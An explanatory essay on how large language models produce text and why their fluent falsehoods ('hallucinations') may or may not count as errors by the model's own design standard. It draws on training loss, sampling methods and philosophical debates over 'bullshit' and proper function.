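# Why a generative model's "hallucinations" are not errors by its own design logic, and what that view means for making models reliable

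## How a language model produces text, and what "hallucination" means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models, which write fluently on almost any subject. The models also produce statements that read well but are false, such as a reference to an invented court case or the wrong date of birth for a real person. Researchers and journalists call such a statement a hallucination.

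Some writers argue that a language model's hallucinations are not malfunctions, although the word suggests that they are. Developers first train a model to continue text plausibly, so the same process, working as designed, can produce both true sentences and fluent falsehoods. An article from the software consultancy Scott Logic compares a hallucination to rolling six sixes in a row, which is rare but doesn't mean the die is faulty. If they are right, a hallucination is not an error by the standard the model was trained to meet, though it may be a serious one for the person who relies on it. Whether the argument holds, and what it implies for making models reliable, depends largely on how models produce text.

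### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. "Born" will usually be one token, while a rare surname may take three or four. The model handles each token as an entry in a fixed list, its vocabulary, and has no direct access to the letters inside. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that when DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), attributes letter-counting mistakes to tokens, which are poorly suited to that task.

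Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form a probability distribution. To compute them, the model gives each token a raw score, then applies a formula called softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Karpathy's blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) gives the example of a small network with a vocabulary of four letters (h, e, l and o) that is being trained to spell "hello". Early in training, after the letter "h", the network gives "h" a score of 1.0, "e" 2.2, "l" −3.0 and "o" 4.1. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities of about 4% for "h", 13% for "e", less than 0.1% for "l" and 84% for "o". The network needs more training, because the correct next letter is "e". Today's models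 have a different internal design and far larger vocabularies, but they finish with the same conversion of scores into probabilities.

To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in. The model then computes a fresh distribution, and the loop runs until the software draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, in which the upright bar means "given":

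p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues advise against blaming hallucinations on this piece-by-piece way of writing. Any probability distribution over whole texts can be split into steps like these, and human speakers also produce one word at a time.

### One birthday, drawn at random

In an illustration from the same 2025 paper, Mia Holdner's birthday is April 1. If a date were a single token and the training text hardly mentioned Holdner, a model given the opening "Mia Holdner was born on" might produce a distribution like the following, in which all the figures are invented.

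| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| April 1 | 0.05 |
| March 12 | 0.04 |
| June 3 | 0.04 |
| September 30 | 0.03 |
| The other 362 dates, together | 0.74 |
| Anything that is not a date ("a", "the") | 0.10 |

The software generates a random number between 0 and 1 and goes down the list, adding up probabilities until the total passes that number. Say the number is 0.11. April 1 brings the total to 0.05, March 12 to 0.09 and June 3 to 0.13, so the draw is June 3. A comma and a year may follow, each from a new distribution, and the finished sentence gives a false date without a trace of doubt. Had the random number been 0.02, the sentence would have been true. The model's arithmetic up to the draw would have been identical. (Settings such as temperature can tilt the draw towards the likelier tokens, but they add no information about Holdner.)

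The model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn the text so far into probabilities. It doesn't look up facts at any step, and it contains no list of birthdays, but the weights can still hold information about them. Albert Einstein's birthday appears many times in any large body of text, so a trained model puts nearly all of the probability on March 14, and almost every draw is correct. The model follows the same procedure for Holdner, but the probability is distributed differently across the possible dates.

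Kalai and colleagues saw something close to the Holdner case when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, as a day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", but the real date is in the autumn. Three different dates are what you would expect from draws from a spread-out distribution, whereas a database with one wrong entry would have returned the same date every time. When three chatbots were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title, year and university, and none had the title or the year right.

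### What training adjusts

The probabilities come from training. Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The training software takes a stretch of real text, reads off the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, and computes a penalty of −log p. The average of these penalties is the loss, the quantity that pre-training minimises:

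loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, and the overall loss is the average across the tokens. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.6, so the loss is highest when the model gives real text a low probability. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. In Karpathy's toy network, one such adjustment might raise the score for the correct letter "e" from 2.2 to 2.3.

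The penalty formula does not include whether a sentence is true. If a page in the training text reads "Mia Holdner was born on April 1", the penalty at the date is −log 0.05, about 3.0, and training raises the probability of April 1. If the page has a misprint and reads "June 3", the penalty is −log 0.04, about 3.2, and training raises the probability of June 3 in the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion to the 2025 paper, stresses that the training text carries no "true/false" labels, only examples of fluent language. Predicting true sentences lowers the penalty to the extent that people wrote true sentences, which they mostly did on well-documented subjects.

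Prediction of this kind is still the foundation of the technology at the end of 2026. According to Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness a predictor trained on a very large body of data. With that essay, OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, published the loss of 13 of its newly pre-trained models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February. With natural logarithms, that means the geometric average of the probability a model gives to the right next token now grows by roughly 17% a year, up from 2%. These figures are for code, much of which is predictable from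 pattern, and they do not measure how often a model gets a birthday right.

Final training is everything a developer does after pre-training to adapt the model to a particular use, such as training it on examples or rewarding it for good answers. Researchers call it post-training or fine-tuning.

A base model is a model that has only been through pre-training. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) call base models "completion machines" in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Given the line "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because lists of quiz questions are common in its training text. People usually talk to an assistant, which is a base model after final training, together with its instructions and tools. According to Raschka, pre-training supplies knowledge, final training makes it accessible, and the surrounding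 software lets the model apply it.

No step in the model itself looks up a fact, but an assistant with web search can look things up and add the results to the text that the model continues. The results may move nearly all of the probability onto the right date, but the software still draws the answer token by token.

### The word "hallucination"

In computing, "hallucination" first described something desirable. Eric Mjolsness introduced the term in his 1986 doctoral thesis, and in 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published an algorithm for "face hallucination", designed to turn a coarse picture of a face into a detailed one by adding detail that the original lacked.

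Karpathy's 2015 post shows the word "hallucinate" moving toward its present meaning. Karpathy had trained a network on Wikipedia text, character by character, and printed samples of its output. One sample contained a Yahoo web address that does not exist. Karpathy told readers that "the model just hallucinated it", then remarked that the network had learned to open and close its parentheses correctly. Another sample imitated the code behind a Wikipedia page, with an invented timestamp and identification number inside tags that all closed in the right order. The post's tone is delighted, and nobody was relying on the address.

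Translation was different because readers rely on the output. In 2017, researchers at Google used "hallucination" for machine translations that were unrelated to the source sentence, and Scott Logic says the word became common in language research at about that time. Meta warned in 2021 that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". The word spread to newspapers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Cambridge Dictionary added the new sense in 2023, though many researchers think the term is misleading.

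### What counts as one

From here on, "hallucination" means a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is either false or unsupported by the material the model was given. This definition is slightly broader than the one in OpenAI's article, "plausible but false statements generated by language models", because it also covers a summary that adds claims not found in its source.

Huang and colleagues call a departure from the supplied material a faithfulness hallucination and a departure from the real world a factuality hallucination. In their example of a faithfulness hallucination, a passage places the Nile's origin in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary places it in "the mountain ranges". Their examples of factuality hallucinations are model-generated statements that Thomas Edison invented the first practical telephone and that the construction of the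 Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence.

A sentence can pass one test and fail the other. If the summary of the Nile passage had added that the river flows through Egypt, the addition would have been true but unsupported by the passage, which names no countries. Conversely, a faithful summary of a mistaken document repeats the mistake. Checking whether a summary is faithful requires only the document, while checking whether a claim is true requires another source.

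An older pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, makes a similar distinction but is used less consistently. In research on summarising and translation, intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source text, and extrinsic ones are claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality, and they class the miscounting of Ds as intrinsic because the word "DEEPSEEK" was in the question.

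Huang and colleagues also count failures to follow instructions as faithfulness hallucinations. In their example, a model is asked to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, but it replies that the capital of France is Paris. That statement is true, so it is not a hallucination under the working definition.

Nonsense is also different from hallucination, though earlier definitions included it. Huang and colleagues report that research on text generation long applied the word "hallucination" to content that was either "nonsensical or unfaithful" to its source. Karpathy's networks produced plenty of nonsense. One trained on the investor Paul Graham's essays wrote "a company is a meeting to think to investors", which is empty rather than false and would mislead nobody. Sensible output is coherent and fits its context, whether or not it is true, so hallucinations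 count as sensible. In their 2026 mathematical treatment, Kalai and colleagues also separate plausible errors from gibberish, which makes up the vast majority of possible strings. Large models now rarely misspell a word or leave a parenthesis open, even straight after pre-training. Their remaining mistakes, such as wrong birthdays, are harder to notice because they look just like correct answers.

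## Error: whether a false output is a mistake by the model's own standard

Calling "June 3" a mistake means measuring it against something. Against Mia Holdner's birth certificate, the date is wrong. Against the text from which the model learned, it does about as well as the true date, since the model gave the two dates nearly equal probabilities. The argument that hallucinations are not errors turns on which of these measures counts as the model's own. It runs as follows:

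1. A thing errs only against some standard.
2. The standard built into a language model is fit to text.
3. A plausible falsehood can meet that standard as well as a truth can.
4. So a plausible falsehood is not an error by that standard.

An output is an error only relative to some standard. "Color" is a spelling mistake in a British exam and correct in an American one. The claim about fit to text concerns the design standard, which is the measure of success that training builds into a system, not the one its users apply. In pre-training, the design standard is the loss.

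Pre-training scores only the probabilities a model gives to existing text, not the sentences the model produces, so "fit" has two senses here. A set of probabilities fits well if it gives real text a low average penalty. A single sentence fits well, in a looser sense, if a model with well-fitting probabilities would be likely to produce it in that context. A well-fitted model can still produce a poorly fitting sentence, because it occasionally samples a very unlikely one.

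### Dream machines and bullshit

The most quoted wording of this argument comes from a social media post by Karpathy on December 9, 2023. "Hallucination is all LLMs do", Karpathy wrote of large language models (LLMs) in a passage that Willison (2023) reproduced on a blog. The post calls them "dream machines". According to the post, a prompt starts the dream, the model's hazy memory of its training documents steers it, and the result is useful most of the time. People call the result a hallucination only when it is false, but the model has done nothing unusual in producing it.

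Karpathy is using the word more widely than the working definition does, for every output, true or false. In that sense the remark describes how models produce text and doesn't excuse the false output. As Neowin's *Bug or a feature?* reports, Karpathy went on to say that what people actually want is for an assistant such as ChatGPT not to hallucinate. An assistant is a far more complex system than the model inside it, and Karpathy accepted that assistants do have a hallucination problem, which developers should fix. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* quotes a comparison from the same post, in which a language model is "100% dreaming" and a search engine is "0% dreaming" and so has "the creativity problem". (That line also says that the language model "has the hallucination problem", which sits awkwardly with the rest of the post.)

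Karpathy also called hallucination the models' "greatest feature", which goes further than saying it isn't a bug. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller, 2026) defends a similar view. It observes that text and video models work satisfactorily only with some degree of fantasy, and it describes ways to adjust the probabilities to encourage it. But a tendency can be useful overall and still produce errors, so this doesn't settle whether a particular false output is an error.

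The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu reached the "no malfunction" view earlier in 2023 and used it to criticize ChatGPT's makers. In Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (Bergstrom and Ogbunu, 2023), they object to "hallucination" because in medicine the word refers to a breakdown in a person's senses or thinking. They object for the same reason to "confabulation", the psychiatric term for filling a gap in memory with an invented recollection. When ChatGPT gives the population of Mars as 2.5 billion, they write, "it's behaving exactly as it was designed to", because its makers built it to give plausible responses and to guess when the training data runs out. They prefer to call the output bullshit. Bullshit seems to require intent, and they attribute it to the makers, who designed the system to impress people without taking care that its output was true.

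The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater developed this idea in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), which Wyatt credits in *Output first* with sparking the current debate. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar keeps track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. A student who hasn't done the reading but wants to sound knowledgeable is bullshitting, even if some of the sentences happen to be correct. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt says the bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts, but does try to deceive people about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to.

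Hicks and colleagues distinguish soft bullshit from hard bullshit. In the recording *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries describes the soft form as an utterance produced without regard for the truth. In the hard form, the speaker also tries to deceive the audience about the nature of the enterprise. The paper argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, and if it has some, they match its design, which is to produce convincing text. ChatGPT is indifferent to truth in both cases. Indifference alone isn't enough, since a rock is also indifferent to truth, but ChatGPT produces text that looks like statements of fact.

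They are more tentative about the hard form. Developers refined ChatGPT through a process much like artificial selection, and many philosophers think selection can give a thing a function or even something like an intention. On their account, ChatGPT's function is to pass for a normal conversational partner, which would deceive people about what it is. They conclude that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its answers are right.

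Many critics find that last step too sweeping. Wyatt takes up an objection by the philosophers Gunkel and Coghlan and compares two outputs. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws its author had missed. It seems natural to call the list bullshit but not the review, although both came from a language model. Wyatt proposes that an output is bullshit if someone offers it as a contribution to an inquiry and it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. That standard comes from the user's inquiry, so Wyatt's proposal doesn't settle what the model's own standard is.

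*Language Without Propositions* (2026), an article in the journal *Philosophies*, accepts the comparison with Frankfurt's bullshitter but qualifies it. A human bullshitter understands truth and could speak truthfully, whereas a language model, according to the article, has no concept of truth to disregard. A hallucinating model is therefore "not mistaken about the world, but altogether indifferent to it". This is close to the conclusion that a falsehood is not an error by the model's own standard, and it depends on the same premise, that training optimises for plausibility and not separately for truth.

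### Whether truth is part of the design

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) rejects that premise and holds that a language model is "designed to yield true sentences relevant to particular queries", and that this is its proper function.

The term "proper function" comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Roughly, a thing's proper function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind has persisted. The heart's proper function is to circulate blood, because doing so helped animals with hearts survive. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function, so a doctor can say it is malfunctioning. The conference abstract *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) explains how philosophers extend the idea to representation. Suppose a pattern of brain activity helped ancestral frogs multiply because it carried information about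 flies. The same pattern in a frog today has the function of carrying information about flies. If it occurs when there is no fly, the frog's brain is misrepresenting its surroundings.

Wheeler puts designers in the place of natural selection. On this view, a thermostat display that reads 70.3 °F states a truth, even though it has no mind, because it does what its makers designed it to do. The same goes for a printer that reports a low ink cartridge. If language models are like these devices, then "Mia Holdner was born on June 3" is a failure by the model's own standard, just as a wrong temperature would be for the thermostat.

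Much of Wheeler's essay concerns a separate question, whether the names in a model's output refer to anyone. Wheeler and a son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank's computer sends it messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to only one of them, even though no employee had either in mind. The general intentions of the bank's staff and programmers are enough to make the name refer, and Wheeler thinks the intentions of a model's designers play a similar role. But Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, argues that a model may refer successfully and still produce falsehoods. The sentence about June 3 is false because it refers to Holdner. A sentence that refers can be true or false, but it takes a further argument to show that the system's job is to make it true. For that, Wheeler relies on what the designers intended.

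An intention becomes a design standard only if training enforces it. A thermostat displays the temperature its sensor measures, and the manufacturer can test each unit against a reference thermometer and reject the inaccurate ones. A manufacturer could instead leave out the sensor and train the display on years of past readings from similar homes. On a January evening, this thermostat would show a plausible January temperature, often within a degree or two of the actual one. The manufacturer would still intend the reading to be true, but nothing in the device would correct it toward the actual temperature. A base model resembles this second thermostat because the pre-training loss has no term for truth.

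Wheeler could fairly answer that the thermostat without a sensor is a bad thermostat because of what its manufacturer intended. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* supports that answer with the idea of a "deployment function", which is whatever people design, deploy or use a system to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next token.

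The same holds for its parts, even if nobody knows what they do. The abstract's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but forming them was still the minerals' function because it helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted. If a part of a language model fails to help answer questions in the way it usually does, it is malfunctioning, regardless of what training selected it to do.

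A false birthday is a failure by this measure. But the measure comes from the people who build, deploy and use the system. A company could change it by selling the model as a tool for writing fiction, with the same weights and training. A deployment function gives people a good reason to call the output wrong, but it doesn't show that the training had a standard of truth.

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever defend the view that systems like ChatGPT have minds. They agree with Wheeler that ChatGPT aims at truth but doubt that the aim comes from its designers. Programmers write the source code with definite purposes, but the weights come from a partly random training process on more text than anyone could survey, and the result is largely incomprehensible to the people who started it. Cappelen and Dever find it hard to see how the designers' intentions could make those weights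 aim at truth.

Cappelen and Dever look for the aim in the model's training history. Most of the people who wrote the training text were trying to say something true, so the text is largely true, and so is the output of a model trained on it. Training also resembles natural selection, because the better a set of weights scores on some training data, the more the next version inherits from it. They argue that if a history of selection can give a heart the aim of circulating blood, it would be arbitrary to deny that training can give a model an aim. In their view, the writers' millions of intentions to tell the truth help make truth that aim.

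If training can give a model an aim, the aim should be whatever the scoring favoured. We can identify it by looking at cases where truth and fit to the text differ. On the page that misprinted Holdner's birthday, the scoring favoured a match with the page. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the frog's brain represents flies or just small, dark, moving things, because the two nearly always occurred together where frogs evolved. Truth and fit also coincide in most training text, but that text contains countless misprints, myths and novels, and on those pages the loss rewarded the match. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, makes a related objection to theories of this kind. These theories became credible through their application to animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and Cojocariu thinks they lose their explanatory force for systems selected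 for linguistic adequacy.

Cappelen and Dever compare training a model to the upbringing of many children, who absorb a lot of mostly truthful talk. But a child who repeats that the stove is cold can also touch the stove to check, and pre-training includes no such check.

They have a better answer to the philosopher Emma Borg, who holds that the norm for model output is "plausibility not truth" because models mix plausible falsehoods with truths and then invent evidence for them. They point out that people are also biased and inconsistent, and eight-year-olds often make things up, yet hardly anyone concludes that people don't aim at truth. This reply works well against an argument based on how many errors a model makes or how strange they are. It doesn't answer the point about misprints, which concerns what training rewards and would apply even to a model that never made an error.

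For a base model, the design standard seems to be fit to text. Final training can change that standard. Suppose a developer asks the model for thousands of birthdays, compares each answer with a checked list, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. If the correct date is April 1 and the model answers June 3, training makes June 3 less likely and April 1 more likely, however plausible both dates looked, so the false date fails a measure that the training applied.

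Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a model straight out of pre-training doesn't produce outputs with "descriptive functions", meaning outputs that function to describe how things are. A model may do so if its final training was for correctness, or for "groundedness", which is agreement with a source. They still deny that such a model makes assertions, because the people who interact with it can't sanction it as they would a person. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, likewise argue that final training on human feedback can connect a model's words to the world in a way that doesn't depend on readers' interpretations. In their reply to Hicks and colleagues, as Wyatt reports it, Gunkel and Coghlan argue that models whose final training was for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it.

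The point about misprints does not defeat these views, because a maker can only enforce a standard through some stand-in. The maker of a thermostat adjusts it to a reference thermometer, which can also be slightly off, but no one says that the thermostat's standard is merely agreement with that thermometer. Similarly, if the checked list of birthdays contains a wrong date, the model is rewarded for giving that date, but the standard can still be truth rather than fit to the list. The list stands in for the truth because people compiled it to be accurate and would correct any errors they found. The pre-training text is different because it includes works such as novels, which nobody would correct for putting cities on Mars.

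Some rewards in final training have little to do with truth. If human raters score the answers and cannot look up Holdner's birthday, the reward goes to whichever answer reads best. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, claim that final training generally pushes models to answer every question, because it rewards polished, complete responses and penalises refusals and hesitation. This depends on what the developer chooses to reward, though they present it as a settled feature of the technology. An assistant's design standard is therefore a mixture that includes truth to the extent that its developer could check answers and did so, which is much easier for arithmetic than for the birthdays of obscure people.

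### Where the training text settles the fact

In Holdner's case, a false birthday can plainly fit the training text as well as the true one, because the text doesn't determine the date. Kalai and colleagues have a theorem about how often this leads to errors, but the argument here requires only that such facts exist.

The population of Mars is a different sort of case, because a great deal of text describes the planet as uninhabited. Imagine that the training text answers the question 100 times, that 98 of the answers are "zero" and that the other 2, from science fiction, are "2.5 billion". To keep the sums simple, treat each answer as one token. A model that matches these proportions has an average penalty of

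−(0.98 × log 0.98 + 0.02 × log 0.02) ≈ 0.10

A model that gives "2.5 billion" a probability of 0.6 and "zero" a probability of 0.4 does much worse:

−(0.98 × log 0.4 + 0.02 × log 0.6) ≈ 0.91

Training would push the second model toward the first, so Bergstrom and Ogbunu's example counts against their claim that ChatGPT was behaving exactly as designed. The false answer fits the text far less well than the true one, and a model that gave it regularly would fall short of the design standard as well as mislead its users. You would have to ask the question many times to prove that a model falls short, because the better model would also answer "2.5 billion" about once in fifty attempts.

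*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) draws a similar distinction. In Type-I hallucination, the model's answer is inconsistent with facts in its training data. In Type-II hallucination, the model generalises wrongly to a case that was not in the data. The answer about Mars is Type-I, and the one about Holdner's birthday is Type-II. But these types don't correspond exactly to failing and meeting the design standard, because training text can establish a fact without stating it, and a model can generalise badly when better predictions were available.

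An example in Cappelen and Dever's book, adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, shows the difficulty. Asked for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, ChatGPT 3.5 replied that Dave Yeates had set it in 1975 by walking the exposed seabed at low tide in about 5 hours and 2 minutes. Asked next whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it said this was impossible, since the Channel is about 21 miles wide at its narrowest point and mostly too deep. The training text may not include a statement that nobody holds this record, but it includes plenty about the Channel's width and depth, and the second answer suggests that the model had absorbed this information.

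The first answer still has some plausibility as text, because questions about world records usually have an answer with a name, a year and a time. The most plausible continuation depends on the context, and a false premise in a question can make a false answer more likely. Ackermann and Emanuilov discuss a prompt which states that Aristotle learned important lessons from Galileo and asks how they influenced Aristotle's philosophy. A model may answer as if the premise were true, even though it gives the right dates for both men when asked directly. They note that the newest models are less likely to do this with this particular prompt. If someone did write that sentence in earnest, the next paragraph of the document might well be just as confused, so a false continuation could be an accurate prediction.

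In other cases, the falsehood is more common in the text than the truth. *Language Without Propositions* cites a study of large bodies of text in which the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains appears substantially more often than the correct statement. Another study found that text collections from before 2020 usually contained many more sentences calling Pluto the ninth planet than a dwarf planet. A base model that repeated the brain myth would meet its design standard, and one that avoided the myth might do slightly worse by that standard.

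A false output is not an error by a base model's own standard when the training text leaves the fact open or favours the falsehood. It is an error when the training text clearly favours the truth in that context. For an assistant, a false output is also an error to the extent that final training rewarded correct answers.

### One process, no malfunction, nothing wrong

People who accept the argument often think it proves more than it does. They may say that true and false outputs come from one process, that nothing malfunctioned, or that nothing went wrong, as if these were the same claim, but each is harder to establish than the one before it.

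That there is one process follows from how models produce text, without any premise about standards. (The numbers inside the model may still differ between a fact it has absorbed and a guess.)

A system can produce true and false outputs by the same process and still be malfunctioning. A stopped clock is right twice a day and wrong the rest of the time, all by the same process, and it is broken. To show that a model hasn't malfunctioned, you need to know what it was supposed to do and whether it did it. In the example of Holdner's birthday, a base model did what its training rewarded. In the example of the population of Mars, the hardware and software could have run perfectly, but a model that keeps answering 2.5 billion has learned badly. "No malfunction" can mean that no part broke or that the system met its standard, and in the Mars example perhaps only the first is true.

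A language model also differs from a stopped clock, which is right only by coincidence. A model gets the date right in an answer about Einstein because people who knew the date wrote it in the training text. This also weakens the comparison with Frankfurt's bullshitter, at least for well-documented subjects, though Hicks and colleagues can reply that good bullshit often contains some truth.

Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains. The forecaster used the same method as on dry days and never said it would stay dry. If it rains on about 30% of the days with such a forecast, the forecast was not a mistake. The probabilities for Holdner's possible birthdays are defensible in the same way. But the reader sees only the one date that the software drew, not how small its probability was. A forecaster who worked like that would spin a wheel marked 30% "rain" and 70% "dry",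 then announce the result as tomorrow's weather. Someone who heard "dry" and got caught in the rain could fairly complain, even though the wheel had the right proportions.

The thermostat display can be wrong without malfunctioning. Suppose it hangs in a patch of afternoon sun and reads 80 °F while the rest of the room is at 70 °F. The device has no fault, and its sensor is correctly measuring the air around it. But the reading is wrong about the room, which is what the person looking at it wants to know. Whoever put it on that wall made a mistake. Similarly, an assistant can answer a question with a false birthday even if every part of it worked as its developer intended.

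A novelist can write that Mia Holdner was born on June 3 without making an error, because readers of fiction don't rely on the date, though the same sentence would be a mistake in a biography. *Language Without Propositions* makes a similar allowance for language models, whose tendency to invent can be useful in art and fiction, where factual accuracy isn't the main goal. But the novelist's freedom to invent depends on an understanding with the reader, and a person who asks an assistant for a birthday hasn't agreed to an invented answer.

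In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, the philosopher Mallory (2023) proposes treating all chatbot output as a sort of fiction. Mallory argues that the output is literally meaningless and that people engage with it through make-believe, as if someone were speaking to them. Mallory also wants to explain how people gain real knowledge from chatbots, and connects this question to how scientists learn from their instruments. The comparison suggests that hallucinations can still be criticized on this view, since an instrument can give a wrong reading even though it doesn't assert anything.

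## Sensible output: what pre-training and final training each contribute

Early language models rarely misled anyone about a birthday, because their sentences usually stopped making sense before they stated a fact. Almost any English speaker would finish "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind". A trigram model, a simple kind common before neural networks, predicts each word from only the two words before it, which here are "out of". It uses counts of how often each word followed "out of" in its training text. "She", eight words back, doesn't affect the prediction, and the probabilities would be exactly the same if the sentence began with "He". If "out of his" was more common in the training text than "out of her", the model gives "his" a higher probability and may well continue with "mind".

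Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, print samples from such models. One trained on Jane Austen's novels produced a man who speaks "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed". Any few words in a row could be Austen's, but the whole means nothing. They also show how much context helps, using perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. After training on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, a model that used no previous words had a perplexity of 962 on text it had not been trained on. Using one previous word reduced this to 170, and using two reduced it to 109.

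Counting word sequences soon stops working as the sequences get longer. Shakespeare's works contain about 885,000 words, with a vocabulary of about 29,000. That vocabulary allows some 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, nearly all of which never occur in the works. A model that uses the three previous words has only seven possible continuations after "It cannot be", and one of its sample sentences, "It cannot be but so", appears word for word in *King John*. To connect "her" with "She", a model would need counts of nine-word sequences, and hardly any of those appear twice in any collection of text.

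Neural networks got around this problem by converting the context into numbers, with similar contexts getting similar numbers. This lets a model make good predictions after a sentence that never occurred in its training text. The transformer, the design behind today's large models, can also use words from much further back, so an earlier "She" makes "her" much more likely.

Longer context fixed this sort of nonsense because the missing information was already in the text. The words "Mia Holdner was born on" make it clear that a date should come next, but they don't determine which date, however much of the text the model can use. A model can therefore become very good at producing coherent text without becoming any better at giving Holdner's birthday. But when a model summarises a document, the facts are in that document, so better use of context can make the output more faithful as well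 as more coherent.

### Choosing the next token

Even a model that uses long context can produce nonsense if the software draws carelessly from its probabilities. One control is temperature, T, which divides each token's score, z, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities (∝ means "is proportional to"):

p(token) ∝ exp(z / T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are. A lower temperature moves probability towards the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly.

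Nucleus sampling removes unlikely tokens altogether. The software ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. It discards the rest and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Jurafsky and Martin use the opening "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", which could continue with "blue", "green" or "clear" but is unlikely to continue with "this" or "refrigerator". If those five words were the whole vocabulary, a model might give them the following scores, which are invented for illustration.

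| Token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Nucleus, threshold 0.9 (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 4.0 | 49.0% | 66.4% | 36.4% | 50.6% |
| clear | 3.5 | 29.7% | 24.4% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| green | 3.0 | 18.0% | 9.0% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| this | 1.0 | 2.4% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 0 |
| refrigerator | 0.0 | 0.9% | 0.02% | 4.9% | 0 |

"Blue" and "clear" together reach only 78.7%, so nucleus sampling adds "green", which takes the total to 96.7%, and stops there.

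Even a 0.9% chance of "refrigerator" matters because the software draws again for every token. If each draw had a 1% chance of producing a nonsensical token, about 87% of 200-token passages would contain at least one. The model would then have to continue from the nonsense, which makes more of it likely.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found this problem in GPT-2, then one of the best language models. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens that together received too much probability. When continuing an article about stranded whales with unrestricted sampling, GPT-2 generated a passage about a mass migration of the "umidauda", apparently a species of bird.

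Always taking the most likely token, the obvious remedy, makes the text start to repeat itself. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens and counted those that ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. When the most likely token was taken at every step, 73.66% of the passages did so, compared with 0.28% of passages written by people. GPT-2 gave a phrase a higher probability each time it appeared, so repetition became more likely once it had begun. People also don't write the most predictable text. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because speakers avoid stating the obvious.

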